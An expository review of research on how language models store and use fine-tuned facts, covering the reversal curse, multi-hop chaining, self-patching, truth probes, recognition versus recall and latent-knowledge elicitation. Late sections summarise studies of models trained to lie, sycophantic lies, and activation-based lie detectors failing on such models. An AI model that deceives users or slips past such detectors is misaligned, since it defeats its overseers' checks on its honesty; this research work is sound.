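The difficulty of reversing a trained fact became widely known in 2023, when Berglund, Tong and colleagues published *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", writing each fact in 30 ways with the description always before the name. The largest version of GPT-3 correctly answered 96.7% of new questions that gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of those that gave the name and asked for the description. When the training sentences put the name first, the model got 50.0% right in the trained order and none in the reverse order, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

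The researchers tried models of several sizes, more data, question-and-answer training, and extra facts stated in both orders, but none of these helped. Yet a model such as GPT-4 could easily infer the reversed statement when the original was in the prompt.

The training loss makes this less surprising. A model that trains on "The capital of Ardenia is Velm" never has to predict "Ardenia" from "Velm", so the loss does not directly reward a link from "Velm" to "Ardenia". One might have hoped the model would form the link anyway, because its pretraining text states many facts in both directions.

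Changing what a model is trained to predict can improve its performance on reversals. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversals.

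Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked for Pfeiffer's son, it could not name Cruise. They collected 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs by asking GPT-4 for the parents, then asked it for the child of each parent. Even with ten tries per question, it named the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning result, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text gave the names in each order, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people.

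### The same text in training and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of giving a model a text more systematically. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on several collections of invented facts, and separately put each collection in the model's prompt. (For the largest collections, they put in only an eighth of the documents, which overlapped a good deal.)

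One collection of facts was Berglund and colleagues' set about celebrities. Given a description, the model had to choose the right name from four. It was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question. This tendency doesn't fully explain the failure. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) also trained a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to produce every celebrity's name on request. After ordinary fine-tuning, it still couldn't reverse the facts by naming the celebrity from the description, even with 16 attempts at each question.

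Lampinen and colleagues also tested models on syllogisms made of nonsense words. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on the statements worked better than guessing, but putting them in the prompt worked much better still. The researchers suspect that some of the fine-tuned model's successes came from association. A model that has often seen X with Y and Y with Z may assign a high probability to a sentence about X and Z without following the logic.

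Their most realistic collection described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words in place of real ones, such as "gruds" for dogs. Fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals on this collection. For example, if the articles state that birds include eagles and, elsewhere, that eagles have wings, the model can infer from the wings that eagles are birds, without reversing either statement. A real gazetteer also describes each place in many ways, so the reversal curse may be less severe for ordinary testimony than for isolated sentences.

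Putting the articles in the prompt did not always work better than fine-tuning on them. The model did poorly with both methods when the articles gave only the larger category something belonged to and the test asked about everything that followed from that. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on syllogisms with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason about text in its prompt to improve the training data. They had a model read the documents and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Training on this larger dataset often gave better results than putting the original documents in the prompt.

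It is less clear that the fine-tuned model had become better at reasoning. If the added text states that gruds are warm-blooded, a model can answer a question about this without combining any facts. Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether reasoning had improved by fine-tuning a model on a second body of facts whose consequences nobody had written out. The earlier additions gave no measurable benefit on these facts, so they had taught the model more conclusions but not how to reach new ones.

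### Chains of two facts

To name the river that flows through Ardenia's capital, a model has to connect Ardenia to its capital, Velm, and Velm to its river, the Sorn. Researchers call the middle item, Velm, the bridge.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training text also answered questions about a spouse's birthplace for 450 other couples, so the models had practice. They recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. When they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance, but they did well when they could write out the intermediate step first.

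The models could sometimes combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Llama 3 8B had some success when both facts had appeared in the same training document. It also correctly answered about 20% of questions that joined a new fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, to a fact from pretraining, such as who created that language. It recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time, so a model that combined them reliably would have scored well above 20%.

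Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, using real facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, none of their six models correctly answered more than 6% of the questions about these facts. The researchers fine-tuned each model on samples of 1,000 facts, written as questions and answers, and gave it two kinds of test.

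In the chaining test, a model might learn that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to name a drug that targets proteins expressed in the embryo. In the intersection test, a model might learn that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and also carries propiolactone, then have to say which protein carries both. These are the results for the biomedical facts:

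| Model | Recall | Intersection | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 79.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 79.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 77.4% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 87.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 81.5% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 79.5% | 18.2% |

The models recalled 97% to 99% of the academic facts. They correctly answered 93% to 98% of the intersection questions about these facts, but only 5% to 8% of the chaining questions. Dai and colleagues call this difference between recall and reasoning the "knowing–using gap".

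The high intersection scores provide little evidence about reasoning, because a model can correctly answer "ALB" by ignoring propiolactone and answering only the question about acitretin. In chaining, the answer to the first question is an intermediate step, so a model that repeats it gets no credit.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a similar gap after changing facts in models by fine-tuning. Models answered two-step questions correctly 81% to 89% of the time when the answer was the newly trained word itself, but only about 30% of the time when they had to use that word to recall something they already knew. The question about the French diplomat in Ardenia is the easier kind, because its answer is "Velm". Asking which river flows through the capital would better test whether a model can build on the fact.

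More training helps models answer some questions that require chaining facts together. Dai and colleagues trained a model on only the facts needed for one such question, with a separate run for each question. With a common method that trains a small set of added weights, models memorized the facts after about ten passes through the training text. They got about a third of the chaining questions right, typically about six passes later. Training all the weights raised this to about 60% for two Qwen models but made no difference for two Llama models. But when the researchers trained a model on 100 to 10,000 facts at once, chaining accuracy stayed between 8% and 18%.

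### Moving a fact to another layer

Dai and colleagues investigated whether the missing information was somewhere in the model when it failed. They moved an internal state from one layer to another while the model processed a single question, a technique they call self-patching. Jang and colleagues had instead swapped internal states between differently worded requests.

Suppose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, has learned the two facts about IGFBP3 but gives the wrong drug when asked about proteins expressed in the embryo. Self-patching would go as follows:

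1. Run the model on the question, and save the vector that it has computed for the word "embryo" after layer 21.
2. Run the same question again. At layer 14, replace the vector for "embryo" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers do their computations as usual.
4. Check whether the model now answers "mecasermin".
5. Repeat this for every pair of layers, which makes 28 × 28 = 784 combinations.

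By layer 21, the vector for "embryo" may contain information about IGFBP3. In an ordinary run, the model then has only seven layers left to find the drug. Moving the vector back to layer 14 gives the model fourteen layers to do so.

Self-patching raised chaining accuracy for every model on both sets of facts, by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the biomedical facts rose from 7.8% to 44.0%. The technique adds nothing from outside the model, so this is good evidence that the model already contained information it was not using.

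However, the size of the improvement is misleading, because Dai and colleagues counted a question as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer, so each question had hundreds of chances. They describe the result as an upper bound. As a control, they inserted vectors from unrelated questions, which raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score only to 15.0%. But the control seems to have had one try per layer rather than one per pair, so some of the difference may come from the number of tries.

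Two other checks suggest more convincingly that the vectors carried the trained fact and did not just disturb the model in a way that happened to help. When Qwen2.5-7B had memorized the facts but could not chain them, moving the vector for the first item (here, "embryo") gave a score of 64%, compared with 14% for a word at a random position. Dai and colleagues also took the vector from the simple question the model had trained on, about what is expressed in the embryo, and put it into the chaining question. Nearly the same pairs of layers worked.

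### Why the model doesn't use the fact

Dai and colleagues think that multi-step reasoning happens mainly in the middle layers, while fine-tuning often stores new facts in early or late ones. A fact stored there can still be recalled, and once the model recalls it, the loss is close to zero, which leaves little training signal to change anything else. In the runs that eventually succeeded, the usable information seemed to spread through the layers until the model could answer without help, while in the others it stopped spreading before that point.

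Moving vectors from early layers into the middle also worked. The simpler explanation, that the model just retrieves the bridge too late, wouldn't account for this.

Shi attributes the problem to how the model represents the fact. For example, fine-tuning a model on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan teaches it to say "Japan" but doesn't give it the internal state it has when it reads about Japan. In one model, the state at a phrase like "the country she is a citizen of" was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases after fine-tuning. When Shi replaced this state with the original model's state on reading the new country's name, accuracy on two-step questions rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%.

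This is good evidence that the second step works once the model has the bridge in a usable form. But Shi's replacement supplied the bridge from outside, so the result is not evidence that the fine-tuned fact was available inside the model. Self-patching is the better test of whether it was.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute a model's failure to chain two facts it knows to its upper layers. They trained a small model from scratch on chains of artificial symbols. It learned to chain facts only if the second fact had appeared in some chain during training. They argue that when the model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn this into a word, so the upper layers aren't trained to look up a second fact. Running the text through the same layers twice improved results, because the model could then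 use what it had learned for the first step in the second.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a related limit in models trained on invented biographies. The models recalled up to 97% of single facts but answered only about 1% of questions that combined facts, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?". When the pretraining text included such combinations for some of the people, accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but it stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else. The models seem to have learned more about those people rather than a general way of combining facts.

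Part of the difficulty existed before fine-tuning. Before Shi changed any facts, the models could answer only 51% to 54% of the same kinds of chain from what they had learned in pretraining. A score of 30% after fine-tuning is therefore 21 to 24 points below their normal performance.

Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), from the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's study of biographies, describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. The best models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, scored only about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that improvement disappeared when the prompt also contained unrelated text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop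 Reasoning in Context?*, also found that models tend to guess when a prompt contains distracting premises. These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

The explanations overlap, and more than one may be right. They all imply that training can leave a fact in a form that works well for producing an answer but poorly for further reasoning. The self-patching results fit this better than the view that the model has learned only a sentence.

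### Attempts to close the gap

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) made up 75 plausible news items and wrote five questions about the consequences of each. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. A model that has understood this should be able to work out that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights did well on such questions when the item was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the item alone. One remedy is to have the model write its own exercises.

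In the most successful method, the model wrote questions about an item, then answered them in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these questions and answers, leaving out the item itself. Larger models then did nearly as well on mathematics and coding as they had with the item in the prompt. The gains were smaller for discoveries, records and political events.

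The layout of the training text made a surprising difference. When Park and colleagues put the news item before each question and answer, the model learned almost nothing. It could already predict the answer from the preceding text, as may also have happened in Jan and colleagues' translation exercises. Park and colleagues worry that textbooks could have the same effect, since they often define a term and then use it for several pages.

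They also found that, in most of their training runs, as a model got better at answering questions about an item from its weights, it got worse at answering them with the item in its prompt. They call this the "curse of overexposure". Longer training often reversed it. They don't know the cause. Anyone comparing fine-tuning with reading should therefore test reading on a copy of the model without the fine-tuning.

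Another approach is to let the model reason before it answers. When Dai and colleagues asked their models to work in two steps, chaining accuracy on the biomedical facts rose from 7.8% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 12.4% to 39.0% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about what it had learned. They first fine-tuned it on invented facts, then showed it a few examples of useful reasoning, and finally rewarded it for correct answers to practice questions. On syllogisms it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It also reasoned well about a second set of facts that was not in the practice questions, which suggests that it had learned a skill. Training on written-out consequences had not achieved this.

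Reversals remained difficult when there was no indirect way to reach the answer. In one successful case, the model was asked to name a diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through the names it remembered, recalled what each person had done, and moved on if this didn't match. A model could similarly find the country whose capital is Velm by going through countries and recalling their capitals. This doesn't require reversing a fact, but it will fail if the model doesn't recall Ardenia or misremembers a capital. Chaudhry and colleagues' model did better than one that answered immediately, but its accuracy on a first attempt was still low.

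Dai and colleagues tried to build self-patching into training. They added a term to the loss that pulls a middle layer's vector for the first item in a fact toward the vector from a later layer. This raised chaining accuracy from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 13.2% to 15.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. Recall hardly changed. These gains are much smaller than the best results of self-patching.

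The method also failed in Shi's experiments, scoring 11% to 25% compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, Shi changed one fact at a time and relied on the model having learned the second step in pretraining, whereas Dai and colleagues taught a model hundreds of new facts together, including both steps of each chain.

Shi's own method trains the model so that a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" a person produces the same internal state as the country's name does in the original model. It scored 62% to 71%, better than the models did with facts from pretraining. But it depends on the model already having a good internal representation of the bridge. A model trained on a lot of text about Japan has one for Japan, but presumably not for Velm if it first encounters the name in a gazetteer. The method may therefore be least useful for testimony about unfamiliar things.

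### Whether a fact that needs help is known

People also fail to combine things they know. Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, had adults read 60 facts, including "Cyanide is found in pips" and, a few facts later, "Apple seeds are called pips". They then asked the adults questions that required combining two facts, for example to work out that apple seeds contain cyanide. Some people scored very low. In a similar task with pictures of objects and faces, Shing, Finke and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating across memory episodes*, found that young adults did better than 12- and 13-year-olds, who did better than younger children.

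Someone can know that pips contain cyanide and that apple seeds are pips without having learned that apple seeds contain cyanide. We don't say she has forgotten about the cyanide in pips because she missed the connection. Similarly, a model that fails the chaining question may still know which drug targets IGFBP3, even though it doesn't know the conclusion.

This defence gets weaker the more often the model fails. If someone could recite all 60 facts but never connect any of them, we would start to wonder whether she understood them or had only memorised the words. Dai and colleagues' models came close to this, since they recalled nearly all the facts but connected very few. However, Shi's models could make about half of the same kinds of connection with older facts, so models of this size have some ability to do it.

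Reversals raise a different problem, because "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" and "Abyssal Melodies was composed by Uriah Hawthorne" state the same fact, so there is no further conclusion to draw. People also have trouble with reversals. A student who has practised translating French words into English may be unable to recall a French word from the English, though she recognizes it at once when she sees it. A model that can get from the name to the description but not back is in a similar position, so it seems better to say that it has trouble finding the fact than that it doesn't know it.

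Whether a model that needs help to reason with a fact knows that fact depends largely on the kind of help. Needing time to think is the weakest reason for doubt, because the model uses only what it has already learned, and we let people work things out before we decide what they know. A reminder is only slightly more help, and teachers often give them. *Integrating educational knowledge* reports that people connect new material to old more successfully when they recall the old material while learning.

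Self-patching is more like stimulating someone's brain in hundreds of places and counting her as correct if any one of them produces the right answer. Success would show that she had stored the information, but hardly that she had known the answer beforehand. On the view that knowledge is the ability to get things right when the situation calls for it, a fact the model can use only after self-patching is not yet available for reasoning, even if the model knows it well enough to answer a direct question.

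A test of whether a model can combine facts should therefore let the model reason first, if that is how people normally use it, and should ask for conclusions that its training text never stated. Under those conditions, Chaudhry and colleagues' model could often work out what followed from the documents, except when it could only reach the answer by reversing the order in which they stated a fact.

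## What a model's internal states show about what it has learned

A model can fail to answer a question about a fact it has learned, or give a right answer that it has only learned to repeat. Researchers have therefore tried to determine what a model has learned by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Their usual tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true.

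### Building a probe

To build a truth probe, researchers collect true and false sentences, run each one through the model, and save the vector that one of the layers computes for the last word. They use the last word because information in these models flows only forward, so only the last word's vector can draw on the whole sentence. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "The earth is round", where the vector for "The" can contain nothing about "round".

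The simplest probe comes from subtracting the average vector of the false sentences from the average vector of the true ones. The difference, w, is a direction that leads from false to true. For a new sentence with the vector a, the probe's output is

σ(w · a)

where w · a means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a probe of this kind.

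The invented example below shows the method using vectors of two numbers, though real vectors contain thousands. The first four sentences are for fitting the probe and the last two are for testing it.

| Sentence | True? | Vector | w · a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (2, 1) | 7 | 0.999 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | Yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Paris is in Egypt | No | (−1, −1) | −4 | 0.02 |
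| Cairo is in France | No | (−2, 0) | −6 | 0.002 |
| Lima is in Peru | Yes | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Lima is in Kenya | No | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.27 |

The true sentences used for fitting average (1.5, 0.5) and the false ones average (−1.5, −0.5), so w is (3, 1). Only the probe's success on the two sentences about Lima is evidence, because they played no part in choosing w. When vectors have thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred sentences for fitting, some direction will separate almost any two groups of them, even if the labels are assigned by coin toss.

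Researchers usually make the test harder by holding out a whole topic, for example by fitting the probe on sentences about animals and companies and testing it on sentences about cities. They also have to choose which layer to probe. If they try every layer and report the best score, luck will inflate it, so careful researchers choose the layer with one set of sentences and measure accuracy with another.

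A developer could then run "The capital of Ardenia is Velm" through a model before and after fine-tuning it on Ardenian gazetteers. If the output rose from 0.5 to 0.9, while the output for "The capital of Ardenia is Dorn" stayed low, the training would have changed more than the model's ability to finish a sentence.

### What the wording gives away

A probe can pass a held-out test just by picking up on wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked for this by training a second classifier on the text alone, using counts of short runs of letters and words. This classifier has no access to the model, so its score (the "floor") is the accuracy one can get without any information about the model's states.

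Garg applied the check to a well-known 2023 result by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported that language models represent truth along a single direction. The text-only classifier got 97% to 99% of their number-comparison sentences right, presumably because a sentence that starts with a number in the nineties and continues "is larger than" is usually true. A probe's high accuracy on such sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

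The result was very different when the test sentences came from another topic. After training on the number comparisons, the text-only classifier scored 49% on sentences about what Spanish words mean in English, which is no better than guessing. The published probes scored 97%. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over the floor that a probe achieves:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

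This is good evidence that the model's states carry information related to truth that isn't on the surface of the text. Probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education or social class did less well under the same check. They are 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the conversation's text is 92% to 98% accurate.

A complicated probe can learn to solve the task by itself, which is one reason to prefer a linear one. Probes can also be fairly accurate on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so researchers sometimes use such a network for comparison.

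### Active and inert facts

Self-patching experiments showed that a model can contain information it fails to use. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) used probes to predict which facts a model will be able to build on. They call a fact active if the model can generalize from it beyond recalling it, and inert in a given task if the model can only recall it.

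Their experiment begins with a relation that a model already knows, such as which continent a place is in. They assign each continent a random animal, so that Paris is paired with "crab", like everywhere else in Europe, and Tokyo with "zebra", like everywhere else in Asia. They fine-tune the model on these pairs for some of the places, without mentioning continents or the rule. Then they test whether a model trained on the pair for Paris also answers "crab" for a European place they left out, such as Munich.

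The training sentences present the animals as emblems in a novel, so the model isn't learning anything false about the real Paris. Each pair of place and animal appears in four wordings, and the test uses a fifth. After 20 passes through the text, every model gave the right animal for every place it had trained on. Failures on the other places therefore can't be due to poor memorization of the training text.

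Nothing in the training text implies that Munich's emblem is the crab, so the model can get this right only by using what Munich has in common with Paris. Mehri and Schütze compare this to guessing that a woman who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French is a native speaker of French. People constantly make such inferences when they learn from testimony, because nobody tells them everything.

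Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured recall and linear readability for each relation. For recall, they checked whether the model preferred "Europe" to the other continents as a continuation of "Paris is located in". For linear readability, they reduced the model's vector at the word "Paris" to 16 numbers and fitted a probe to predict the continent from them. They always tested the probe on places it had not been fitted to.

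They did this for 11 models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, and 70 relations, such as a company's headquarters or whether a town has a large or small population. They compared the relations within each model. A correlation of 1 would mean that generalization rose in an exact straight line with the other measure. The ranges below cover all 11 models.

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with generalization afterwards |
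|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall and three other factors | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The three other factors are the number of possible answers, the number of places or other subjects in the training text, and how often those subjects occur in a large collection of pretraining text. A correlation of 0.9 means linear readability accounts for about 81% of the variation in generalization across relations. The choice of animals made hardly any difference. On the smallest model, Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and events, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

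The models' mistakes fit the same explanation. If a model assigns the zebra to Munich, this corresponds to the mistake "Munich is in Asia", and one can check whether the probe would also have ranked Asia highly. The probe's top three answers included 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among the subjects. For the original model's top three answers before fine-tuning, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Neither set of answers accounts for most of the errors, but the errors matched the probe's answers more often than they matched the original model's.

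Part of the correlation may be unsurprising. The probe learns from examples to sort places into groups by continent, and the fine-tuned model learns to sort the same places into the same groups under other names. A relation that is easy for one to learn is likely to be easy for the other. Still, the experiment shows that a simple probe, using only states from before the fine-tuning, predicts well what the whole model can do afterwards. This remains a correlation, since nobody made a relation easier to read from the states and checked whether generalization improved.

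A model may still know an inert fact, just as someone can know that pips contain cyanide without connecting this with apple seeds. Mehri and Schütze also define inertness relative to a task, so a fact that is inert in one task could be active in another.

The experiment tested facts from pretraining, so we don't know what the result would be for facts learned through fine-tuning. One could test this by fine-tuning a model first on testimony about which Ardenian towns lie in which province, and then on an emblem for some of the towns. If the model extended the emblems correctly to the other towns, it would have used the testimony to learn something else rather than just repeating it.

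### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

A truth probe demands less of a model than an open-ended question does, because the sentence already contains the fact. Researchers can make the same comparison without a probe by asking "What is the capital of Ardenia?", which tests recall, and separately asking "Is Velm the capital of Ardenia?", which tests recognition. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked both abilities as models learned new facts, lost them, and learned newer ones.

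The researchers made up 150 facts about subjects such as politics and medicine, including a cure called Hoibalbali for an invented disease. They wrote each fact in ten ways and fine-tuned a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences. The training text contained no questions. At every pass through it, the researchers asked each model to name the cure, then tested recognition by asking whether Hoibalbali was the cure and whether a wrong candidate was. A model that accepted every candidate would score only 50% on recognition.

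In all four model families, models learned to recognize the right cure before they could recall it. For a period, they could reliably tell it from a wrong one but could hardly ever name it. With more training, recall caught up with recognition in most of the models, but never in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it didn't show when either ability appeared.

The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. Recall collapsed, but recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models. A test of recall alone would therefore overstate how much these models had forgotten.

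Recognition is easier for the model than recall largely because it requires only a choice between yes and no, while recall requires producing one name out of a huge number of possible ones. People also find it easier to pick a name from a list than to come up with it, and a student who can only pick it from a list has usually learned something.

However, Davidson and colleagues' last experiment suggests that the models may sometimes have acquired something closer to familiarity than to knowledge. They replaced the answer for each fact in the training text and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to confirm an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. It is as if a model gave Dorn as the capital of Ardenia, then also accepted Velm when asked to confirm it.

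Accepting both the old and new answers is not always a contradiction, because a disease can have two cures and no training sentence had stated that the old answers were wrong. A country with one capital is a clearer case. Someone who reads that the government has moved to Dorn normally stops believing that Velm is the capital, even without being told that it no longer is. If a model doesn't do this, its "yes" may only mean that the two names appeared together in its training data.

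The pattern also appears in much larger models and with real facts. On questions about the American pop charts, the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting another top-ten song. Whether GPT-5.4 counts as knowing the scores of basketball games from around 2013 depends on how it is questioned. When asked for a score, it was right 50% of the time, but when shown one, it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

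### A small study of training on false facts

If fine-tuning can teach a model a new claim, it might also disrupt how the model separates truth from falsehood in general. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses a truth probe to test this in two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on machine-written documents that took something false for granted. The documents gave wrong instructions for baking cakes, reported a dwarf planet that doesn't exist, or claimed that the results of calculations depend on where they are done.

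Each model was then given 40 plainly true or false statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The table gives the probe's average output for the true statements minus its average for the false ones, which would ideally be 1.

| Fine-tuning text | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
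| False mathematics | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Travel bookings | not tested | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | not tested | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | not tested | 0.75 |

The difference shrank after training on each of the false claims, and it still shrank when the author fitted a new probe to the fine-tuned model. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* concludes that false facts specifically make true and false statements harder to separate. The last row of the table counts against this. Training on ordinary mathematics problems had nearly as large an effect as the false claims had on average, so any unusual training text might do the same.

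This is also a very small study, with 40 test statements, two small models and three false claims. Even in the worst case, the true and false statements remained far apart, with average outputs of 0.70 and 0.03. The results are a reason to repeat the experiment with more statements and larger models, but they don't establish that training a model on one lie makes it worse at recognizing unrelated truths.

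### Whether the probe has found a belief

A probe that has done well on every test so far may still have found a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being the sort of thing people often write, rather than truth itself. For example, probes that Levinstein and Herrmann fitted only on sentences without negation were right about just 37% to 41% of negated sentences about science, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

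A score well below 50% is more revealing than one of 50%, because the probes were wrong in a systematic way. They seem to have responded to the earth, the sun and orbiting, and largely ignored the "not". In the invented example above, if "Lima is not in Kenya" has the vector (−1, 1), the weighted sum is −2 and the probe outputs 0.12 for this true sentence, close to its output for "Lima is in Kenya".

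Levinstein and Herrmann next added the original science sentences to the training set, along with 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on negated science sentences rose only to between 53% and 60%. They accept that more negated sentences would probably produce a better probe. More fundamentally, they worry that a classifier trained on labelled examples can always learn to detect something that matches the labels in those examples but doesn't match truth in other cases.

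Later work has answered part of this objection. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes how other researchers first showed that certain states influence the model's output, then probed those states and found directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. Garg's retest supports this finding. Probes fitted on ordinary and negated sentences about cities scored 96% to 99% on negated sentences about translations, where the text-only classifier scored 50%. Negation, at least, no longer seems to be a serious obstacle if the probe's training sentences include it.

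*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes generalize much less well when a model needs a few steps of computation to judge a statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were nearly perfect on the type of statement they were fitted to, but those fitted on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, didn't generalize to ordinary true and false statements. A probe fitted on every type at once did well on all of them, so the model seems to have a general direction for truth, though finding it may require varied examples.

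*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), by contrast, found that the directions separating correct from incorrect answers in different tasks were nearly perpendicular. For example, if w is (3, 1) for geography and (−1, 3) for arithmetic, moving along one direction doesn't change the other probe's output. A model like this could represent truth separately in each area, and a probe fitted on capitals might be useless for medicine. Both results can hold for the same model, because a direction can work fairly well in every area without being the best one for any of them.

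Even a probe that tracks truth perfectly might be reading information that the model never uses. Researchers can test this, as Herrmann and Levinstein proposed, by altering the state and observing whether the model's answers change. In the invented example, the vector for "Lima is in Kenya" is (−0.5, 0.5). Adding w gives (2.5, 1.5), which the probe would classify as true with near certainty. If the model then answers "true" when asked about the sentence, and adding a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the direction of w helps produce the answer.

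According to *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, Marks and Tegmark found that moving activations along their truth direction changed models' judgments of what was true. This is the best reply to the objection that probes only find correlations that don't affect a model's output. But the finding only covers how models judge statements when asked to, and a belief about Ardenia's capital should also affect actions such as addressing a letter.

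Fine-tuning makes internal states harder to interpret because it can change how they relate to what a model says. *Did You Lie?* reports on 13 models trained to say things contrary to what they concluded in their written reasoning. Lie detectors that read activations worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but did much worse when training had taught it to lie. A probe that works well on the original model may therefore mislead on the fine-tuned one. When Anthropic tested ordinary truth probes on false claims implanted by fine-tuning, the probes often marked the claims as true.

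### Why correct answers can't guarantee honest ones

One might hope to avoid probes altogether by training a model to report what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee this. They call an answer truthful if it is true. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if it is the model's own best guess, that is, if for every other possible answer y′

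P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the model observes)

where P is the probability according to the model's own picture of the world. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and rules a player offside is honest but not truthful. For a sufficiently capable model with enough information, Friedl and colleagues show that the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. It therefore seems sensible to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

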